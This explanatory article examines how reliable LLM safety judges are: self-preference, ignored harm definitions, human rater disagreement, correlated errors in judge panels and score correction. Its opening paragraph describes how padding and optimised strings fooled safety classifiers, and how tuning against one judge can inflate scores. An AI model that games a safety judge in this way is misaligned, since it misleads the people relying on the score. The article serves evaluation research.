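Some changes were designed to fool the judge. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, a classifier called WildGuard missed all 50 harmful responses, although it had made the fewest errors on the originals. Gao defeated the HarmBench classifier on 21 of 30 responses by using its internal calculations to find a misleading string of text. An ordinary system is unlikely to produce such a string by accident. Harmless padding is much more common, and a developer that repeatedly tunes a system against one judge might unintentionally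 increase the padding in the system's responses.

### A definition of safety that the judge does not follow

Errors can also depend on the topic, because the judge may apply a different definition of harm from the one in its instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most of the tests the judges classified users' requests, but the paper reports a consistent pattern for models' responses.

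The judges were about as accurate with a conventional written definition of safety as without one. They may have been using the definition, or they may have been applying a similar standard already and ignoring the text. To find out, the team changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral content on a sensitive subject as unsafe, such as a request for resources about self-harm. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

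The judges could follow unusual rules in other settings, and most had no difficulty with a definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the team removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the requests into categories 1 and 2 using the same criteria, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new rules. The team's explanation is that safety training gives the models a fixed idea of what counts as unsafe, which written instructions only partly override. The ball-sports test partly supports this, because the Claude models and one small Cohere model misjudged 15% to 45% of requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport.

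Some judges adapted to the altered definitions much better than others, and those that followed one tended to follow the other. This may help explain why, in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to apply a clause about regulated advice that other judges ignored.

When a developer has its own policy, the judge will make more errors on some topics than on others. Suppose the policy forbids detailed advice on medicines, but the judge considers such advice acceptable. The judge will be accurate on weapons and hate speech but miss many violations about medicines. A system that often breaks the medicines rule will then look safer than one whose failures are in the other areas.

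Judges respond more readily when given facts they lack. Explaining recent slang in 194 English requests raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06 on average. Unrelated explanations made no notable difference.

### Judges that prefer their own family

Many judges belong to the same model family as the systems they score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes a conflict of interest when a model family grades safety-filtered versions of itself. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so a researcher measuring favouritism has to separate it from differences in quality.

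*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that confusion can be. Judges from four open model families chose the better of two answers to 194 general prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge rated text it had written itself. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its support for the others suggested a bias of 16 points, while the same method found almost none in the Yi judge.

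The team then held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. The difference was 7.6 points for both families, and the average over all four families was 6.7 points. Adding people's preferences to the analysis as a measure of quality did not reduce the difference.

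Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference. The judges were 2024 models and changed their choice in 55% of cases when the answers swapped places, so current judges may be more or less biased.

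Recent studies outside safety testing have also found that judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text. All of them showed some self-preference, though GPT-4o showed relatively little.

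There is less evidence from safety tests, and it points against self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, compared failure rates under several leading models as judges and found no strong sign that they judged models from their own families more leniently. *MHSafeEval* (2026) also reports no self-preference in a test of mental-health conversations, but its argument is weak. It looked for higher agreement between GPT-4o-mini and an outside judge on OpenAI's models, whereas a judge that favoured its own family should agree with an outside judge less often on that family's models.

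*MHSafeEval* found that agreement between the two judges depended on the model being tested. The judges agreed on 62% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 and 41% of those from Llama 3.1, whose developer had made neither judge. At least one judge therefore made errors at different rates on different systems, and choosing a judge from an unrelated family would not have prevented this.

Safety judging may be less prone to favouritism than choosing between two good answers, because many safe responses are plain refusals and familiar phrasing is unlikely to change the verdict on those. But a small bias would matter when scores are high. If, in every 100 responses from its own model family, a judge marked one extra harmful response as safe, it would raise a score from 98% to 99% and halve the apparent rate of harm.

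### Newer and larger judges

Recent general-purpose models can agree closely with people. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the judge never scored a model from its own developer. On 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, the judge and a human annotator agreed closely on whether the response gave usable harmful content (kappa 0.86). The sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses, so refusals alone do not explain the agreement, but the human labels came from only one person.

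A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared three judges on the same 200 responses and found 93% agreement for GPT-4o-mini, 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the three.

False alarms also remain common on some material. *AICompanionBench* (2026) asked models to judge conversations between people and AI companions. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of the harmless conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. Rates across all the models ranged from 3% to 90%. A judge with a 26% rate would wrongly flag about 250 of the 975 harmless responses in the running example, and the developer would publish a score of around 73%. These conversations were probably harder to judge than those in a typical safety test, but a companion app would need a judge that could handle them.

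*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as judges of 200 responses that people had also labelled. On borderline responses, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no verdict on 8 of the 200 responses, and a tester would have to exclude these or count them as harmful or harmless.

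The sample also contained 10 harmful responses that another judge had confidently passed as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught the same one and missed the other nine. GPT-4o-mini missed all 10. The models may fail to recognise the same kinds of harm, or the annotators may have applied a different threshold for harm. The two annotators disagreed on 29 responses in the study despite using the same hazard guidelines, so the human labels are also uncertain.

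## What human labels can settle

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by treating people's labels as the correct answers. But people disagree about harm even when they follow the same guidelines, so the same verdict can be right by one person's label and wrong by another's. The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on why the raters disagreed and how the researchers combined their ratings into one label.

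### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between raters: they may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the definition of harm may be unclear, or they may hold different values. The first calls for better training and checks, and the second for a rewritten definition. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts.

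Examples of all three appear in DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a public dataset that records who the raters were. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe.

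Some raters were careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Others seem to have misread the task, which was to rate the chatbot's last reply. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters flagged conversations in which only the user had said something harmful. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since their published summary refers to harmful content in "the conversation".

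Neither the definition nor the instructions made clear whether replies that changed the subject were safe. Some raters considered it unsafe for the chatbot to move on without correcting a user's offensive or false statement, but the experts labeled such replies safe.

Ratings also differed by the raters' background. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated raters called the reply unsafe, and most raters with a high school education or less called it safe.

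Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to each person's labels, such as "unsafe if the chatbot is friendly and changes the subject", and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. This shows where a rater departs from the experts, but the researchers had to infer why, because they did not ask raters for their reasons. Judging by their total of 43,050 ratings, they also kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo's team had removed, so some of the rules may describe careless work. They acknowledge that unclear definitions and differences in values overlap, because deciding whether a change of subject is safe requires a value judgement.

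### Differences between groups

After the removals, DICES had 104 raters, with 13 to 25 in each of five racial or ethnic groups. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues found that some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but when agreement was measured as the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White raters ranked highest and multiracial raters lowest. A group that calls most conversations safe can score well on the second measure for the same reason that raw agreement looks high when harm is rare.

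Groups also differed about particular conversations. In one, a user claimed the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe, and a majority label hides these objections.

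They warn against using such differences to predict an individual's views or treating them as caused by age or race. The groups are also small. In a group of 13, one person can reverse a 7–6 majority.

### Experts, lay raters and each other

The in-house experts who write rater guidelines also labeled every conversation in DICES. One expert labeled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. These labels differed from the lay majority's on 34% of conversations. The experts labeled 30% of conversations unsafe when the majority labeled them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%.

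A judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore agree with the lay majority only 66% of the time. The safety score for these conversations would also be 26 points lower with the expert labels than with the lay labels. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary output, because the researchers chose many unsafe conversations. The expert labels are the better reference for whether a reply broke the developer's rules, and the lay labels are better for whether the public would object to it.

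Specialists can disagree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses to invented mental-health messages. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. After 90 minutes of joint practice, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm and how well it acknowledged the limits of an AI system.

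Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on ADHD, though the average difference was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

The lowest figure was for acknowledging an AI system's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another accepted any response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

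Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree because they have different clinical philosophies, and that better measurement cannot resolve this. That seems too strong for this quality. A rubric that specified whether the reminder was compulsory would probably have removed much of the gap, although someone would still have had to decide whether to require it. With only three raters, the study also cannot show whether the differences are between schools of psychiatry or only between these individuals.

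Precise criteria can help raters agree. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write criteria for responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were apparently not specialists reached substantial agreement when they applied the criteria. People can therefore apply these criteria consistently, but clinicians could still disagree about whether the criteria cover every important harm.

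Averaging expert ratings can make a judge look better than the experts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's view. Two language-model judges reached at least 0.63 on every quality against the experts' average. The paper warns that this does not mean the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

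### How many raters are enough

Researchers often collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the most common label. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough.

Few real datasets have enough ratings for such a test, so the team built a simulator. It generates human ratings from patterns fitted to a real dataset, along with labels from two models. Model A's labels follow the same patterns as the human ratings, and Model B's are made slightly worse. The researchers compare both models with the human ratings and calculate how easily chance could have produced A's lead. Because they know A is better, they can see which combinations of items and raters reveal it. The models label items as a safety judge does, so the results also suggest how many human labels testers need to tell a better judge from a worse one.

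Three of the five datasets cover safety or offensive text: DICES; a set of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity; and D3code, a set of 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The other two come from questions about job-related tweets. The team tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 raters per item.

The table shows the smallest budget that reliably revealed a fairly large difference between the models, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. The middle column uses accuracy, which compares only the most common labels. The last column uses total variation, which compares the full split of labels. For example, if 60% of people's labels and 90% of a model's labels are "harmful", the total variation is 0.3.

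| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

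Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the findings for practitioners in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise that three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if testers divide them well. The opening summary of The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* is stronger and says that at least ten raters are needed. The table supports that advice for measuring the range of opinion, but for accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets.

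A tester who can collect 1,000 ratings and only wants to compare a judge with the majority should therefore label many responses, perhaps 1,000 once each or 500 twice. To learn how opinion divides, the tester could instead have 20 people rate each of 50 responses. The same group's *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting more ratings on fewer items can make comparisons more reproducible at a lower total cost.

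The smallest rating budgets would be risky in a real safety test. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. That can be enough in a simulation that makes one model worse according to a general rule, but it could easily miss a real system's failures if those failures all concerned one topic. The researchers did not validate their results on newly collected ratings.

They also treated ratings of different items as independent. But a rater who is strict on one item is likely to be strict on others, so ten people who each rate 100 responses do not supply 1,000 independent opinions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while preserving each rater's habits. On the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

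On DICES, the new method needed 5,000 ratings for accuracy, at 40 per conversation, compared with 1,000 in the earlier study. It needed 5,000 even when it ignored raters' habits, so those habits do not explain the increase. The habits mattered more when the difference between the models was smaller. The method then needed 25,000 ratings for accuracy when it ignored the habits, and even 50,000 were not enough when it accounted for them. Starting with 1,000 ratings is reasonable, but that may be far too few to compare two similar judges.

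### A response that splits the raters 6 to 4

Suppose ten people rate a response from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means harmful and 5 means severely harmful. Six give it a 3 and four give it a 1. Three common ways of combining the ratings give different results.

| Rule | Result | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful | The four dissenting ratings and the closeness of the vote |
| Mean rating | 2.2, which is below the threshold for harm | The division into two camps, since nobody gave a 2 |
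| Any serious objection (at least one 5) | Not harmful | The six ratings of moderate harm |

If one of the six is a toxicologist who notices a dangerous dose and gives a 5, the majority verdict stays the same and the mean rises only to 2.4, but the response now counts as harmful under the serious-objection rule. That rule protects against dangers that most raters cannot recognise, but it also gives every rater a veto. If each rater has a 5% chance of objecting seriously to a harmless response, a panel of ten will flag it 40% of the time, and a panel of 100 more than 99% of the time. Testers who use this rule need to keep the panel the same size and check the objections.

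A majority vote is unstable when raters are closely divided. If 60% of all possible raters would call a response harmful, a random panel of three will reach that verdict 65% of the time and a panel of five 68% of the time. If 95% would call it harmful, a panel of three will reach that verdict more than 99% of the time. A small panel is therefore adequate for obvious cases, and testers could save extra raters for responses on which the first few disagree.

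### Noise or information

The case for removing disagreement comes from measurement science. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* argues that a procedure cannot be measuring anything about a model if it gives a different result each time, and lists disagreement between raters as one source of inconsistency. A developer also needs a single answer when deciding whether a response broke its policy.

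Aroyo and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement between raters, because safety depends partly on social and cultural context. Jafari and colleagues add that an average of conflicting expert ratings may not match any expert's judgement.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out as more raters are added, but differences between groups remain. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would call a response harmful. A large panel drawn equally from both groups would give a figure of about 50%, while one with 70% of its members from the first group would give about 62%. Both results are reliable, since they would repeat with new panels of the same makeup, but they differ because the panels have different proportions of each group.

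Disagreement is therefore noise when it comes from careless rating, but not when it comes from different standards, as it did among the psychiatrists. Testers often cannot tell the two apart from the ratings alone, and Aroyo and colleagues say this problem needs more work. Testers can exclude raters who fail checks set in advance, clarify the definition, and have people rate the disputed responses again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect values or expertise, and testers should report it.

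### What has to be fixed before a judge is "accurate"

In the running example, the judge catches 15 of the 25 harmful responses. Suppose ten people rated every response, and a response counts as harmful if at least six of them called it harmful. Suppose also that all ten called the 15 caught responses harmful, but they split 6 to 4 on each of the 10 that the judge missed.

If the tester requires seven votes instead of six, the 10 disputed responses count as harmless. The true unsafe rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, and the judge's sensitivity rises from 60% to 100%, although neither the judge nor the raters changed any verdicts. A tester who chose the rule after seeing these results could make the judge look perfect.

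Before looking at the judge's verdicts, the tester should choose the raters, define a safe reply, and set a rule for resolving disagreements among them. The choice of raters matters because policy staff, clinicians and members of the public can give different answers to the same question. The definition has to cover foreseeable disputes, such as whether changing the subject is a safe reply. The judge's accuracy is then how often it matches the verdict those raters reach using that definition and rule.

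## What a panel of judges adds

A panel is a group of judges that label the same responses, together with a rule for combining their verdicts. When one judge makes a mistake, the others may outvote it. Suppose three judges each match the human label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right on 51.2% of responses (0.8³) and exactly two on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. With five judges the figure is 94.2%, and with nine it is 98.0%.

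Mathematicians call this the Condorcet jury theorem, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It holds only if each judge is right more than half the time and the judges' mistakes are independent. If three independent judges are each right on only 40% of some difficult kind of response, taking a majority vote lowers the accuracy to 35%.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Independent judges are hard to find because language models learn from similar text and developers train them in similar ways. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the same nine harmful responses. If three judges always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no more accurate than one judge.

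Most panels fall between full independence and identical errors. Statisticians describe them with an effective number of judges, which depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula for the effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of their errors by k, but if the errors have correlation ρ, the resulting variance is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times larger. The effective number is how many independent judges would have the same variance. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7.

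In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of five was worth about 2.0. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. For independent judges of the same accuracy, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

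Newer models can have even more errors in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Their errors correlated at 0.60, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, while the individual judges averaged 71%. The three-point loss may be chance, but three independent judges of that accuracy would have reached about 80%.

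Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. On RewardBench, a general test of choosing between two answers, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, and those of Google's Gemini models at 0.40. The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07.

A panel with a low effective number of judges can still have an accurate majority. On RewardBench, the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an effective number of 1.4, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 that included five small open models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right less often (91.5%), probably because the small models made more mistakes.

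Correlated errors also make results look too certain if a tester counts every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare two sets of responses on 100 pairs, which gave 1,000 votes. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of resampled tests when they treated each vote as an observation, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one. Similarly, if three judges each gave a verdict on the 1,000 responses in the running example, the sample size would still be 1,000, not 3,000.

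### How the combining rule changes the score

Suppose 1.45% of a system's responses are harmful, and each judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99. One judge would flag 2.0% of the responses, which matches the 20 flags in the running example. The table shows what three of these judges would report under three rules, if their errors were independent.

| Rule | Harmful responses caught | False alarms per 1,000 responses | Flagged share | Published score |
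|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 70% | 10 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Any judge flags | 97% | 29 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| Majority flags | 78% | 0.3 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| All three flag | 34% | almost none | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The "any judge" rule is useful for screening, when people will review the flagged responses and missing a dangerous one would be serious. It makes a poor safety score because about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. Majority vote comes closest to the true rate here, so it is the most reasonable of the three rules for estimating that rate. Requiring unanimity suits a list of confirmed failures, where a false accusation would matter, but as a safety score it would miss about two-thirds of the harmful responses.

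The gaps between the rules shrink as the judges' errors become more correlated. If all three judges always gave the same verdict, every rule would produce a flagged share of 2.0%.

### When unanimous judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether agreement among its four classifiers predicted correct verdicts. Its researchers defined a Judge Concordance score, where p is the share of judges that flag a response:

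score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split 3 to 1, and 0 when they split 2 to 2. The researchers averaged it over the responses to each of 100 harmful requests and found no reliable link between these averages and the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

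The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. It was 17% to 30% on these responses, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. When exactly one of the other three was right, the fourth judge's accuracy was 34% to 45%.

These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary output, because the dataset contained only responses that a fifth classifier had flagged. Voting also adds little when judges are this close to chance, even if their errors are uncorrelated. If three independent judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right about 57% of the time.

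Agreement was much more informative in *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how language-model agents act when they face risks. When its five judges were unanimous, they matched the reference label 97.7% of the time. On the 140 cases where only a majority agreed, the best single judge matched the label 60.7% of the time. But the published counts imply that the judges were unanimous on only about a third of the cases. Unanimity is better evidence when the judges have already proved accurate on similar material, which the judges in the coin-flip study had not.

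Judges can also be too lenient as a group. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 medical answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A majority vote cannot remove leniency that every member shares. Requiring all four judges to approve an answer seemed to work better than a majority vote that counted ties as passes, but this is only a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

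### Panels in published benchmarks

Scale AI's *Fortress* ranks models on more than 1,000 prompts about weapons, terrorism and other crimes. Each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response gives harmful help. OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer every question, and the majority answer counts. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions with a majority "yes", and a model's risk score is its average harm score over all prompts.

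Voting on each question can give a different result from voting on the whole response. Suppose one judge answers "yes" only to the first of two questions, another answers "yes" only to the second, and the third answers "no" to both. Two of the three judges found harm, but the harm score is zero because neither question has a majority of "yes" votes.

All three judges are also ranked on the leaderboard. If one of them favours its own responses, its vote changes a result only where the other two disagree, so the majority rule limits self-preference but does not eliminate it. The leaderboard reports a margin of error for each score but no error rates for the judges.

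*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean and English benchmark that follows the same method, publishes a validation of its judge panel. Two people answered 1,489 of the rubric questions, and the researchers tested all 2,024 possible three-judge panels from 24 judge configurations. The panel that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.882 on them but only 0.754 on prompts adapted to a Korean setting and written in Korean. The researchers instead chose HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2, whose F1 score stayed between 0.783 and 0.864. Testers therefore need to validate a panel, like a single judge, on the kind of material it will judge.

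*AILuminate* (2025) is a benchmark of 12,000 confidential test prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its panel of judges combines safety classifiers with general-purpose language models given special instructions. MLCommons keeps the members and the combining rule secret so that developers cannot use the panel as a filter to get a perfect score. It chose the rule mainly to avoid passing harmful responses, and accepted a high rate of false alarms as a result.

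*AILuminate* grades a system by dividing its flagged share by that of a reference system, one of the best-scoring small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires a flagged share of at most 0.1%. MLCommons argues that this comparison substantially reduces the effect of judge error, because the panel's bias affects both systems.

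This works less well for ratios than for differences, because dividing one rate by another does not cancel the false alarms. Suppose 1% of the reference system's responses and 4% of another system's are harmful, and the panel's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The panel would flag 5.9% of the reference system's responses and 8.6% of the other's. The ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.46, and the less safe system would be graded "Good" instead of "Poor".

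MLCommons has since published error rates for the panel in a related benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 859 labelled responses, the panel passed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones, the best balance among the panels tested. Nine people labelled 40 of the responses, and one person labelled the rest. Unlike Scale AI, MLCommons excluded the panel's members from the ranking.

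The panel's 37.9% false-alarm rate on the labelled responses cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If it did, the panel would have flagged at least that share of all responses, even if none were harmful. It flagged only 11.1% of responses to plain requests and 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the rest. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, but consider the panel stable enough for relative grades.

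### When a panel beats its best member

In a 2024 study, Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out that they compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. The table compares each panel with its best member, except in *ROK-FORTRESS*, where the comparison is with the best single judge from all 24 configurations.

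| Source | Task | Majority of the panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% accuracy | 71.8% |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% accuracy | 84.2% |
| Kohli | More likely explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% accuracy | 91.2% |
| Kohli | Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% accuracy | 95.5% |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* | Responses to users with symptoms of psychosis | kappa 0.74 | kappa 0.75 |
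| *ROK-FORTRESS* | Harmful help in English and Korean | F1 0.831 | F1 0.824 |

The panel wins twice, by very small margins. The *ROK-FORTRESS* result is also biased towards the panel, because the researchers chose the best of 2,024 panels using the same labels they used to score it.

A panel gains most when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Even if their errors are independent, one judge that is right 90% of the time and two that are each right 70% of the time will reach a correct majority only 86.8% of the time, so the best judge does better alone. Giving better judges more weight did not solve the problem in Kohli's tests. The more stable methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

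But a tester needs human labels to know which judge is best. Without them, using a panel reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. In the psychosis test, the weakest judge had a kappa of 0.56 with the human consensus, compared with 0.74 for the panel. A panel can also give a verdict when one of its judges declines to answer. The most accurate single judge in *ROK-FORTRESS*, Claude Opus 4.5, gave verdicts on only 77% of the material, while the chosen panel gave verdicts on all of it.

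### What a panel is good for

A panel shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge, if the developer publishes each judge's result. If three judges flag 12, 20 and 45 of the 1,000 responses, the developer can report a range of safety scores from 95.5% to 98.8%. Ma and colleagues similarly checked their ranking under six judges separately. This range is not a confidence interval, and the true rate may lie outside it if all the judges miss the same harm.

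Split verdicts also help testers decide which responses people should review. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial reports, three language models disagreed on 616 items, and human experts disagreed on 60.2% of those. Assuming three experts gave yes-or-no labels, their overall agreement implies that they split on only about 28% of all items. Many of the items that split the models were therefore also difficult for people.

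With the three independent judges described earlier, people could review the 43 or so responses that at least one judge flagged and find nearly all of the 14 or 15 harmful ones. If the judges made identical mistakes, that review would cover only 20 responses and miss 30% of the harmful ones, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the responses that every judge passed.

A majority vote limits the influence of one unusual judge. On a panel of three, if two judges are independent and each right 80% of the time, they disagree on 32% of responses, and the third judge's vote decides the result only on those. But in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a majority of the six judges would have overruled Claude Haiku 4.5 on most of the regulated advice, even if it was the only judge applying the instructions correctly.

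## Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Epidemiologists faced the same problem with screening tests, which miss some people who have a disease and give a positive result for some who don't. The share of people who test positive therefore differs from the share who are ill. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that estimates how many people are ill from how many test positive. Testers can apply it to a safety score by treating the judge as the screening test and harmful responses as the cases of disease.

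### From flags back to harmful responses

The correction starts from the rearranged formula for the flagged share:

f = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1, which is Youden's J, gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The subtraction removes the false alarms, and the division makes up for the harmful responses the judge missed. In the running example's original table, the judge caught 15 of 25 harmful responses and flagged 5 of 975 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate was 0.51% and its J was 0.595. Applied to the flagged share of 2.0%, the formula gives (2.0% − 0.51%) / 0.595 = 2.5%, the true unsafe rate.

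*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a simpler correction, which multiplies the score by the judge's precision. Testers would reach the same answer if they then divided by sensitivity (2.0% × 0.75 / 0.60 = 2.5%). But precision falls as harm becomes rarer, so testers cannot reuse it for a system with a different rate of harm. They can reuse sensitivity and specificity if the judge behaves the same way on both systems.

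A developer with 20 flags in 1,000 responses could have any of the three judges below, and would publish "98% safe" each time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true unsafe rate | Corrected safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 70% | 99% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 70% | 98% | 0% | 100% |

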